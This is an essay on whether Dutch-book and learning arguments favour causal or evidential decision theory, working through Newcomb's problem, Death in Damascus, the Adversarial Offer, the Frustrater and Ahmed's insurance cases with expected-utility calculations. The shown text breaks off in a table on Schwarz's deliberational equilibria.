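# Dutch Books and Learning as Justifications for Causal or Evidential Decision Theory

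## Causal and evidential decision theory, and what a Dutch book is

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. The standard answer is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the act's possible results (numbers for how good each would be), each weighted by the result's probability. Causal decision theory and evidential decision theory are two versions of this answer that differ over which probabilities to use. In causal decision theory, an act's value depends on what it would bring about, holding fixed whatever the agent cannot affect. In evidential decision theory, an act's value is the utility the agent should expect on learning that it performs the act, so good things that the act merely indicates also count in its favour.

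Causal and evidential decision theory give the same advice for most everyday choices. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about the choices where the theories differ, without reaching a consensus. Betting arguments seem to offer a way to settle the dispute. A Dutch book is a set of deals that each look fine when offered but together lose money whatever happens. If an agent who follows one of the theories would accept a Dutch book, its reasoning seems to be flawed. Another approach is based on learning instead of bets. On this view, an agent's expectations about its acts are right when they have survived testing against what happened after it acted.

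### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The night before, a predictor with an excellent record put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this and cares only about money.

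| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential decision theorist ranks the acts by their conditional expectation:

E(U | a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Here s ranges over the possible states of the world, P(s | a) is the agent's probability for state s given that it performs act a, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in that state. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent thinks the predictor is 95% likely to be right. One-boxing then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000, and two-boxing has 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. So the evidential decision theorist takes one box. They would do the same with a far less accurate predictor, because for accuracy q the two values are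 1,000,000q and 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q, and the first is higher whenever q exceeds 0.5005.

A causal decision theorist uses the counterfactual expectation, the utility the agent would expect if it were to perform the act:

E(U | do(a)) = Σ P(K) × U(a, K)

Each K is a causal hypothesis, a full account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does now. The agent uses its probability for K without conditioning on the act. In Newcomb's problem, the two relevant hypotheses are that the million is in the box whatever the agent takes and that the box is empty whatever the agent takes. If the agent gives each a probability of one half, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. The difference is $1,000 for any other probabilities too, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more under either hypothesis.

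That formula comes from David Lewis, who argued in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981) that rival versions of the theory had more in common than it seemed. One of those versions appears in Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978). Their agent evaluates an act by weighting each outcome by the probability of the statement "if I were to do a, this outcome would follow". *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, by Gallow, shows that the two formulas give the same number under a few assumptions, mainly that there is always a fact about what each act would lead to. Without that assumption, the Gibbard and Harper version gives wrong answers in simple cases. Suppose someone charges $100 for a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and there is no fact about how the coin would land. Then "you would lose $99" and "you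 would lose $100" both have probability zero, so the ticket has an expected value of zero and buying it looks as good as refusing. Lewis avoids this problem by letting each K specify only the chances that an act would give to its outcomes. Gallow's larger claim is that all the founders of causal decision theory valued acts by counterfactuals, even where they wrote mainly about causes.

The best-known argument for two-boxing imagines a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. Whether it is empty or full, the friend wants the agent to take both boxes, because doing so adds $1,000. The agent already knows what the friend would advise, so the argument concludes that the agent should take both. One-boxers reply that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers compare this to advising people to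 fly business class because business-class passengers are rich. On their view, the one-boxers were lucky in the boxes they faced, and every one of them would have received $1,000 more by taking both.

A decision problem can be Newcomb-like without involving a predictor. An act only has to be evidence about something it does not cause, so that the two expectations differ. Schwarz's second example is a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike. Each prisoner gets 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 8 years. Confessing is better whatever the partner does, so the causal decision theorist confesses. But a prisoner who is 80% confident that the partner will choose the same way should expect 2.4 years given that they stay silent and 4 years given that they confess, so the evidential decision theorist stays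 silent.

Some defenders of evidential decision theory reply that it agrees with causal decision theory for agents who know their own minds. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Someone who notices the desire already has evidence of the gene, and smoking adds no more. Once the agent has taken the desire into account, the probability of cancer is the same whether or not they smoke, so the two theories agree. This is the "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells extended to Newcomb's problem in the early 1980s. It requires a good deal of self-knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Simon Huttegger, who has worked out a recent version, allows that the theories may still disagree when the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

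### Death in Damascus

Causal decision theory gives a settled answer in Newcomb's problem, but Gibbard and Harper also described a case where its answer changes as the agent deliberates. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there. Death works from an appointment book written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies only if the book names the city he is in.

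Let surviving be worth 10 and meeting Death be worth 0, and suppose for simplicity that the book is never wrong. Write p for the man's credence (his degree of belief) that he will go to Aleppo. Since he trusts the book completely, p is also his credence that the book says Aleppo. The entry is already in ink, so he holds it fixed when he works out what each journey would bring about:

E(U | do(Aleppo)) = 10 × (1 − p)

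E(U | do(Damascus)) = 10 × p

If he starts out fairly sure that he will stay, with p = 0.2, then Aleppo is worth 8 and Damascus 2, so he decides to ride. But then he expects to be in Aleppo, and p rises to 0.8, which swaps the values. The causal recommendation flips each time p crosses one half. If the book is right only 90% of the time, the values are less extreme, but the recommendation still flips at one half. The conditional expectations don't depend on what the man believes about his plans. With the perfect book they are 0 for either city, so the evidential decision theorist is indifferent.

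Causal decision theorists call a choice ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is confident of making it. Two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem. Neither city is ratifiable for the man in Damascus, though tossing a coin would be if Death could not foresee how it lands.

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, argues that the flipping is not a fault in the theory, because a rational choice should rest on everything the agent believes when choosing, including what it has just learned by deliberating. If the man keeps revising his credence in small enough steps towards whichever city currently looks better, he ends up at p = 1/2, where the two look equally good and he can only pick arbitrarily. If he also has a small reason to avoid the journey, worth 1 unit, he ends up at p = 0.45 instead.

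I find the value at that resting point more troubling than the flipping.

At p = 1/2, the man calculates a counterfactual expectation of 5 for each city by holding the book's entry fixed and giving each entry an even chance. This is correct by the causal formula, but he is certain that he will die in whichever city he goes to, so he expects 0 from the option he takes.

### The classical Dutch book

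Frank Ramsey remarked in passing in "Truth and Probability" (1926) that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could have "a book made against him by a cunning bettor". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the tradition to that remark. Bruno de Finetti gave the idea its usual form in *La prévision* (1937). He identified a person's degree of belief in a proposition with the price at which the person would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true. He called degrees of belief coherent if no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

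Suppose a football fan has credence 0.3 in a home win, 0.4 in an away win, and 0.8 in "one side or the other wins". The third number should be the sum of the other two, since both sides can't win. A bookie buys a $1 ticket on the home win from the fan for $0.30 and a $1 ticket on the away win for $0.40, then sells the fan a $1 ticket on "one side or the other wins" for $0.80. The fan has now paid ten cents more than they received. If either side wins, the fan collects $1 on one ticket and pays out $1 on another. If the match is a draw, no ticket pays. The fan therefore loses ten cents whatever the result, and the bookie can guarantee this without knowing anything about football.

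A similar method works against prices that break any of the basic axioms of probability. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss to someone whose prices obey the axioms. Hájek argues in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the Dutch book argument needs the converse, because if obeying the axioms gave no protection, the threat of a book would be no reason to obey them. Likewise, a book against causal decision theorists favours evidential decision theory only if evidential decision theorists escape books of that kind.

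The argument also assumes that credences match betting prices, and that an agent values a package of bets at the sum of their separate values. Hájek notes that prices can differ from credences when the agent sees a correlation between the proposition and the bet, or even between the proposition and the act of placing the bet. Newcomb-like problems involve correlations of this kind. Bets on one's own acts are especially awkward, because a bet that pays if the agent goes to Aleppo also gives the agent a reason to go.

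### Conditional bets and books made over time

De Finetti also used bets to define conditional probability. A conditional bet on rain, given that the barometer falls, pays $1 if the barometer falls and it rains, and nothing if the barometer falls and it stays dry. If the barometer does not fall, the bookie refunds the price. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.5 to the barometer falling, and probability 0.8 to rain if it does. The agent should then price the conditional bet at $0.80, because two ordinary tickets with the same combined payoff are worth $0.80 to the agent. The first pays $1 if the barometer falls and it rains, and is priced at $0.40. The second pays $0.80 if the barometer does not fall, which matches the refund, and is also priced at $0.40. If the agent priced the conditional bet any differently, a bookie could make a certain profit by buying the cheaper of the two packages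 from the agent and selling the agent the other.

The usual rule for what the agent should believe after the barometer falls is conditionalization: on learning E and nothing more, the agent adopts its old probabilities given E as its new ones. David Lewis devised a Dutch book against people who plan to break this rule. Paul Teller reported it in 1973, crediting Lewis, and Lewis published his own version only in 1999. It is a diachronic Dutch book because the bookie offers the bets at different times.

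Suppose our agent plans to move to a credence of 0.6 in rain, instead of 0.8, if the barometer falls. In the evening, the bookie sells the agent the two tickets that make up the conditional bet, plus a small side bet. If the barometer has fallen by morning, the conditional bet has become a simple bet on rain, and the bookie buys it back at the agent's new price.

| Deal | Price paid in the evening | Received if the barometer falls | Received if it does not |
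|---|---|---|---|
| Buy: $1 if it falls and it rains | $0.40 | a $1 ticket on rain | nothing |
| Buy: $0.80 if it does not fall | $0.40 | nothing | $0.80 |
| Buy: $0.20 if it falls | $0.10 | $0.20 | nothing |
| Morning: sell the rain ticket | – | $0.60 | no deal |
| Total | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.80 |

The agent pays $0.90 and gets back $0.80 either way, even though every price was fair by the agent's own credences at the time. The loss equals the gap between the two credences in rain multiplied by the probability that the barometer falls: 0.2 × 0.5 = $0.10. If the agent instead planned to end up with a credence in rain above 0.8, the bookie would swap sides on each bet.

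The recipe works only against someone who has a plan for updating their credences. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that a bookie has no such strategy against someone who wakes up with a credence of 0.6 but had no rule for reaching it, because the bookie could not know the evening before which side of the bets to take. The possible pieces of evidence must also be mutually exclusive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dmitri Gallow has shown that if they overlap, a bookie can make a diachronic book even against people who conditionalize.

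### Sure losses, expected losses and changes of mind

In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla argues that van Fraassen's book against people who do not defer to their own future credences does not guarantee a loss. The bookie makes the last offer only if the agent's later credence has a certain value, so the bookie has to read that credence without error. If the bookie sometimes misreads it, the agent comes out ahead in some outcomes. Rescorla argues that Lewis's book against planned violations of conditionalization survives the same scrutiny. For any book against a decision theory, then, one has to ask what the bookie must know, and whether the agent still loses in the outcomes where the bookie is wrong.

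An expected loss is weaker than a sure loss, since the agent loses on average but may win in a particular case. It can also be much worse. Hájek compares losing a penny for certain with a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars, and any sensible person would choose to lose the penny. The poor record of two-boxers in Newcomb's problem is not a Dutch book in either sense. A two-boxer facing the 95% accurate predictor can expect $51,000, which is less than a one-boxer can expect but still a gain, and has a one in twenty chance of getting $1,001,000.

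Dutch books are also easy to confuse with dynamic inconsistency. An agent is dynamically consistent if its earlier preferences about a later choice match its preferences when the time comes. Causal decision theorists can fail this test in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor has examined them, becoming someone who one-boxes would cause the million to appear, so by the causal formula a binding commitment to one-box is worth up to $899,000, the difference between $950,000 and $51,000. Once the boxes are filled, they prefer to take both. The standard defence, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that cultivating the disposition to one-box can be rational even though one-boxing is not.

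Evidential decision theorists face a corresponding problem, which Brian Skyrms noticed in 1982 and Schwarz sets as an exercise. Before the choice, the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays $100,000. An evidential decision theorist who sees the contents will take both boxes, since the choice is no longer evidence about what is inside. If the predictor foresees this as reliably as it foresees anything else, the agent expects $51,000 if it refuses to pay, and $850,000 if it pays and then takes only the opaque box. It therefore pays to avoid learning what is in the box.

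Neither case is a Dutch book as it stands. An agent can change its mind without accepting a losing set of bets, and the football fan lost ten cents without changing their mind. But changes of mind and losing sets of bets often occur together. The agent with the barometer values a rain ticket at $0.80 in the evening, on the supposition that the barometer falls, but plans to sell it for $0.60 in the morning, so the bookie profits from the difference.

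Philosophers disagree about whether losses spread over several choices count against a decision theory. Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory, starts from a principle that two-boxers like, which is that you shouldn't choose an act if you know it would leave you worse off than some identifiable alternative. According to Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. Causal decision theorists commonly reply that an agent controls only the choice in front of it, and that a sequence is rational if each choice in it was. On that view, an overall loss does not by itself show that any of the choices was a mistake.

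Two questions remain about using betting arguments to choose between these theories. Do the arguments favour either theory once followers of both have faced the same bookies? If they do, is the loss suffered by followers of the rival theory what makes the favoured theory right, or only a symptom of some other fault in the rival?

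## Buying a box from a seller who predicts the buyer

Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem may miss out on a million dollars, but they don't lose any of their own money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which a causal decision theorist hands over money despite being free to walk away.

In a case called the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy, which means both boxes if she expected him to buy nothing. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer knows the rules, cares only about expected money, and has no random device whose result the seller can't predict.

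| | Seller predicted B1 | Seller predicted B2 | Seller predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An evidential decision theorist calculates the expected contents of B1 given that he buys it. There is a 0.75 probability that the seller predicted the purchase and left the box empty, and a 0.25 probability that the box contains $3. The expected contents are 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so buying B1 for $1 loses $0.25 on average. The same holds for B2, so he buys neither box. This calculation assumes that the seller's prediction is 75% accurate given each purchase, not just on average over everything the buyer might do.

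A causal decision theorist holds the contents fixed. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller predicted B1, B2 and neither. B1 contains money unless she predicted B1, so its expected contents are 3(p₀ + p₂), and those of B2 are 3(p₀ + p₁). The three probabilities sum to 1, so the two boxes together are worth:

3(p₀ + p₂) + 3(p₀ + p₁) = 3(1 + p₀) ≥ 3

At least one box is therefore worth $1.50 or more, and buying it has a counterfactual expectation of at least +$0.50. This holds however accurate the seller is, provided that the contents are already settled, the seller always fills at least one box, and the buyer has definite probabilities for her predictions and ranks his options by expected money.

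After paying, the buyer agrees with the evidential valuation because he now knows which box he took and gives it a one-in-four chance of containing anything.

The seller can profit with any accuracy above 50%, not just 75%. If her accuracy is ½ + ε, she can choose any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). With 55% accuracy, a prize of $2.10 works, because the causal decision theorist values at least one box at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys contains 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average.

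### Paying to avoid the offer

The Adversarial Offer is not yet a Dutch book, because the buyer comes out $2 ahead one time in four. Oesterheld and Conitzer considered letting him return the box afterwards for a small fee, which would make the loss certain. But a buyer who knew about this option would foresee returning the box and so would not buy it. They therefore put the extra deal before the offer.

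In the second scenario, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes, and he knows that on Tuesday he will follow causal decision theory and buy one. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event and uses the seller's accuracy to forecast its result, so he expects to lose $0.25 on it. He pays the $0.20 to avoid that larger loss.

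His loss is now certain, because he loses the fee whatever the seller predicted on Sunday. He could have guaranteed himself $0 by refusing on both days. The seller also doesn't need to know more about the boxes than the buyer does, because a third party could make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to the seller closed.

The buyer's problem is the purchase he expects to make on Tuesday, not the fee he pays on Monday. An evidential decision theorist who expected to follow causal decision theory on Tuesday would pay the fee too.

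Causal decision theorists can defend their change of mind in Newcomb's problem, because they lose their influence over what is in the opaque box once the predictor has examined them. Here the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the buyer can't influence it on either Monday or Tuesday. The only difference between the two days is that the buyer forecasts the purchase on Monday and chooses it on Tuesday.

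### Spencer and Wells's envelope

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells published a closely related case, the Frustrater, in 2019. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope that holds $40. The two boxes hold $100 between them. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to take one box, the $100 is in the other. If the predictor expected the agent to take the envelope, each box holds $50. Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, note that the causal values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one box is worth $50 or more and causal decision theory never ranks the envelope first. But suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and its errors split evenly between the other two predictions. An agent who takes a box should then expect 0.05 × $100 + 0.05 × $50 = $7.50, which is less than the $40 in the envelope.

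Here the causal decision theorist gives up a sure $40 but doesn't pay anything. In 2021, Spencer added an earlier choice between a room with $35 and a room where the agent faces the Frustrater. A causal decision theorist who expects to take a box in the second room chooses the $35, though the second room also offers a guaranteed $40. This is the opt-out scenario, except that the agent ends up with a smaller gain instead of a loss. *Frustration and Delay* describes a similar case in which a causal decision theorist turns down a free $1,000 that comes with a five-minute wait before choosing between two boxes.

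### Can a cautious buyer refuse?

Solomon (2025) argues in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that the envelope appeals to people because they dislike risk, and that a causal decision theorist can dislike risk too. Solomon uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's formula for valuing an option, which starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p) instead of p, where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r expresses the agent's attitude to risk. In Solomon's example, r(p) = p², so a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of its value.

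Suppose the agent gives probability 0.5 to the predictor having expected it to take the envelope and 0.25 to the predictor having expected it to take each box. A box then pays at least $50 with probability 0.75 and $100 with probability 0.25, so its risk-weighted value is 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = $31.25. This calculation uses only unconditional probabilities, and it leads the agent to take the $40.

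The same formula applies to the Adversarial Offer, where buying a box is worth −1 + 3q² if q is the probability that it contains $3. If the buyer sets q at 50% for each box, buying one is worth −$0.25, so he refuses. But refusing makes him 75% confident that the seller predicted this and filled both boxes. If he splits the other 25% evenly between the seller having predicted B1 and having predicted B2, each box has a 0.875 chance of containing $3, and buying one is worth about +$1.30. To keep refusing, he would have to turn down a 0.875 chance of $3 for $1, which few people are cautious enough to do.

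The Frustrater has a milder version of this problem. An agent who is 90% sure that the predictor expected the envelope values each box at $45.25, again more than the envelope's $40. Solomon accepts that risk aversion doesn't always favour the envelope, and also considers agents whose credences settle gradually as they deliberate. If the predictor is 90% accurate and r is the same, such an agent ends up indifferent between the three options but about 85% confident of taking the envelope. In the Adversarial Offer, the same calculation leaves the buyer only about 5% confident of refusing. The results differ because each box holds $50 when the predictor expects the agent to take the envelope, only $10 more than the envelope holds, while a buyer the seller expects to refuse can get a box containing $3 for $1.

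A seller who is right 80% of the time can also profit from a cautious buyer by raising the prize to $4.50. At least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing the prize, so buying that box is worth at least −1 + 4.50 × 0.25 = +$0.125 by the risk-weighted formula. The box he buys costs $1 but contains only $0.90 on average. Caution also makes the opt-out more attractive. On Monday, a buyer who expects to buy a box on Tuesday values the original offer at −1 + 3 × 0.25² ≈ −$0.81, so he would pay four times the fee to avoid it.

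Solomon's second reply for causal decision theorists is to reject risk aversion and dismiss the envelope's appeal as a mistake. This reply is weaker against the Adversarial Offer, because the case for refusing the boxes is that buying them loses money on average, which can matter even to someone who isn't risk-averse.

### Doubting the seller's accuracy

A causal decision theorist might deny that anyone could predict him so well. In *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, Lu makes this argument about a version of the Damascus case in which the man can pay to toss a coin that Death can't foresee. Lu argues that past behaviour is a poor guide to such a strange encounter, and that simulating the man's thoughts doesn't help either, because his reasoning leaves the two cities tied and something arbitrary has to break the tie.

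*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) extends this idea with a two-stage problem from Arif Ahmed, in which a participant chooses boxes and then bets on whether the predictor foresaw the choice. A causal decision theorist who plans both steps together can keep changing his mind. Neal imagines this participant registering his current choice with a button, with the choice becoming final at a moment he can't anticipate. He presses whenever the other option looks better, so the result depends on the exact timing of the presses, which something as minor as an uncomfortable chair could alter. On this account, unstable causal reasoning is a way of randomizing, and the predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail to reach even 80% accuracy. Neal says the argument may also rule out the Adversarial Offer, but leaves the question open.

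If it does extend to the boxes, a buyer who keeps switching between them has good reason to doubt the 75% figure, however well the seller has predicted other people. That doubt can protect him on Monday, when he pays the $0.20 only if he thinks she is right more than about 73% of the time. It doesn't protect him on Tuesday, because the causal valuation of the boxes doesn't depend on her accuracy. He buys a box whether or not he trusts her predictions, and he loses money on average if she predicts even slightly better than chance and has set her prices accordingly.

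So the buyer would be safe only if his choices were as unpredictable as a fair coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that people are bad at this even when they try. By October 2020, one rock-paper-scissors program had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. A deterministic computer program cannot be unpredictable to a seller who has its source code, since she can run a copy. Even an arbitrary tie-break is predictable if the program always goes alphabetically.

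If the seller predicts with a copy of the buyer, the buyer might be that copy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study causal decision theorists who take this possibility seriously. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to take one box. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the opaque box, so the expected gain over taking both is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

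This doesn't make refusal stable in the Adversarial Offer. Suppose the buyer thinks he is equally likely to be real or simulated, wants the real buyer to do well, and expects his counterpart to refuse. If he is real, both boxes are full and buying one gains $2. If he is simulated, the real buyer refuses anyway and loses nothing. So buying is worth $1 on average, and refusing is worth $0. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the version of causal decision theory they study works badly for agents who can't randomize. If the real and simulated buyers can each randomize independently, the best plan is to buy each box with probability one third. This plan gains about $0.67 on average, and causal reasoning supports it.

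### Tossing a coin

The buyer could choose a box by tossing a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict. If she has filled one box, he finds the money half the time and gains $0.50 on average. But causal decision theory gives him no reason to toss the coin, because the value of tossing it is the average of the two boxes' values, which is never higher than the value of the better box. At best he is indifferent, and he may then break the tie in a way the seller can predict.

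Some causal decision theorists would require the buyer to randomize, because neither buying a particular box nor refusing is ratifiable. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond with a seller who watches for a coin toss and empties both boxes if she sees one. Tossing the coin would then cause the buyer to lose his dollar, which gives him a causal reason not to toss it. He goes back to choosing a box directly, and the original argument applies. The seller has to empty the boxes after she sees the toss. If she instead predicted the toss the day before and left the boxes empty, a buyer who suspected this might refuse both boxes, for a good causal reason.

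The scenario already assumes that the seller can predict a buyer's deliberate choice. Detecting that he is randomizing is arguably no harder, even if he does it in his head.

### Accepting the loss

Causal decision theorists can also say that the buyer does nothing wrong and is unlucky to face this seller. Lu defends this view with two penalty-kick cases, in both of which the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar on his hand. If the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements until the last moment, the gadget is worth using. If the goalkeeper decides which way to dive when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget would scar the kicker's hand without helping him.

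The second verdict is hard to accept if the goalkeeper still saves 99% of deliberate shots with his eyes closed, because kickers who used the gadget would score about half the time and the rest would score once in a hundred attempts. The verdict sounds right mainly because nobody believes such a goalkeeper could exist. Someone who does believe it faces the original disagreement again, about whether to use the conditional or the counterfactual expectation.

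Lu adds that one can invent a demon to punish followers of any theory, so doing badly against such a demon is little evidence against a theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that no theory does best everywhere, since a problem can reward people for using a rival. But a demon who fines causal decision theorists for their beliefs gives them no way to avoid the fine, whereas the buyer could have kept his dollar by buying nothing, and the seller applies the same rule to everyone. These differences make it much harder to blame the buyer's loss on the circumstances, though a causal decision theorist can still insist that buying was the better bet given what the buyer believed at the time.

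### Refusing the boxes and still two-boxing

Many people would like a theory that two-boxes in Newcomb's problem but refuses the seller's boxes. One proposal is to judge whole plans in advance, but the buyer still ends up buying a box. On Monday, refusing both offers is a better plan than paying $0.20, whatever the boxes contain, so he doesn't pay the fee. But buying a box looks better still, for the same reason as before, and he loses $0.25 on average.

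Borchert and Spencer show how hard it is to accept both verdicts by combining Newcomb's problem with the Frustrater. The envelope again holds $40, but the boxes now share $200. The agent may also pay $20 for the envelope, and a second predictor adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if it expected the agent to pay. Paying resembles one-boxing, so a two-boxer shouldn't do it, and someone who prefers the safe option in the Frustrater shouldn't take a box. An agent who holds both views should therefore take the envelope for free. But with perfect predictors, paying has the highest conditional expectation ($60, against $40 for the free envelope), while at least one box has a counterfactual expectation $60 above the free envelope's. No weighted average of the two expectations ranks the free envelope first. Two recent theories were designed to respect both intuitions, but Gallow's recommends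 taking a box and Spencer's recommends paying.

Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss a more promising idea, which is to drop the assumption that the buyer has a single probability for each prediction. He might instead consider a range of probabilities, including some on which B1 is almost certainly empty and some on which B2 is, and judge each option by its worst expected value across the range. Buying either box then has a worst-case expected loss of nearly $1, so he refuses. He still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is $1,000 better on every probability in the range. In Borchert and Spencer's problem, he also takes the free envelope if the range is wide enough, since the worst cases are $40 for the free envelope, $20 for paying and $0 for a box.

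The same rule also makes the buyer turn down good bets. Suppose a stranger who has made no prediction hides $3 in one of two boxes and sells either one for $1. A buyer who has no idea where the money is, and no coin to toss, would refuse, even though picking a box independently of where the money was hidden would gain him $0.50 on average.

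## Betting that one's own choice was predicted

The buyer in the box offer is certain to lose money only when he pays to avoid a purchase he expects to make. In Psycho Insurance, a player accepts two deals in turn and loses $0.50 overall, whatever the predictor expected. Ahmed presents this case as a diachronic Dutch book against causal decision theory in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014).

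A reliable predictor has already predicted whether the player will press a button. Pressing costs her $1 if the predictor expected her to press and pays her $1 if it expected her not to. Not pressing pays nothing. After choosing, but before learning the prediction, she may bet that it was right. The bet pays $0.50 if it was and costs $1.50 if it wasn't. She knows all of this from the start.

| | Predictor expected her to press | Predictor expected her not to press |
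|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

If she presses the button and takes the bet, she loses $1 on the button and wins $0.50 on the bet if the prediction was correct. If it was wrong, she wins $1 on the button and loses $1.50 on the bet. She loses $0.50 either way, and she could have kept her money by doing neither.

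To see why a causal decision theorist might do this, start with the bet. If the predictor's accuracy is r, the bet is worth 0.50r − 1.50(1 − r) = 2r − 1.50, which is positive when r is above 75%. A player who trusts the predictor more than that will therefore bet whatever she does with the button, and she knows this when she reaches the button. If q is her credence that the predictor expected her to press, her options are worth:

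E(U | do(press)) = −0.50

E(U | do(not press)) = −1.50q + 0.50(1 − q) = 0.50 − 2q

Pressing is better whenever q is above one half. At q = 0.7, leaving the button alone is worth −$0.90, so the causal decision theorist presses to reduce her expected loss. An evidential decision theorist leaves the button alone and bets, which is worth $0.40 on average if the predictor is 95% accurate.

The bookie doesn't need to know what the predictor expected, because the player's total is the same in both columns. But he needs a player whose q is above one half. If q is below one half, she doesn't press the button, takes the bet, and probably wins $0.50 from him.

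In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed traces such losses to the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering. Under causal decision theory, the player ignores what pressing the button would indicate about the prediction while she is deciding whether to press it. Once she has pressed it, she uses that fact as evidence about the prediction when she decides whether to bet.

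### Newcomb Insurance

Ahmed's book also contains a related case with two boxes. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box. After choosing, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
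|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A player who trusts the predictor will bet "right". Knowing this, a causal decision theorist takes one box if she thinks the predictor expected her to, and two boxes otherwise. But reversing both choices would have paid $50 more under either prediction, so her choices violate the sequential version of Ahmed's principle against knowingly choosing a worse option.

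Evidential decision theorists violate the principle too, since they take one box and bet "right". Neal notes that Ahmed accepts this, because he aims to show that two-boxers can't use "you could have done better" against their opponents. Evidential decision theorists also violate the principle in Psycho Insurance, where their pair of choices pays $0.50 less than pressing and not betting, whatever the prediction. The principle therefore counts against both theories, and the certain loss is the only part of Psycho Insurance that counts against causal decision theory alone.

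Causal decision theorists usually reply that an agent controls only her present choice. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* adds that in Newcomb Insurance the better sequence differs from the chosen one at both steps, so she can't reach it by changing only one choice. The same is true of the losing path in Psycho Insurance. Suppose the predictor expected the player to press, and she presses and bets. Doing neither would have saved her $0.50, but betting without pressing would have cost her $1.50, and pressing without betting would have cost her $1. Her two choices are like two friends who can't talk and who each go to the worse of two cafés because each expects the other to be there. Unlike the friends, she can think through both choices beforehand, so she doesn't have their excuse.

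### Three places where deliberation can stop

In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz replies that a player who thinks it through will not press. Because she trusts the predictor, her credence that it expected her to press rises and falls with her credence that she will press. Starting with q = 0.7 does no harm by itself, since the value of q matters only when she decides. Schwarz treats the predictor as practically infallible, even about what she will do if she never makes up her mind. Her deliberation then appears to have three possible stopping points, which he calls equilibria.

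| State | q | What she expects to get | Causal value of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided to press | about 1 | −$0.50 | not pressing: −$1.50 |
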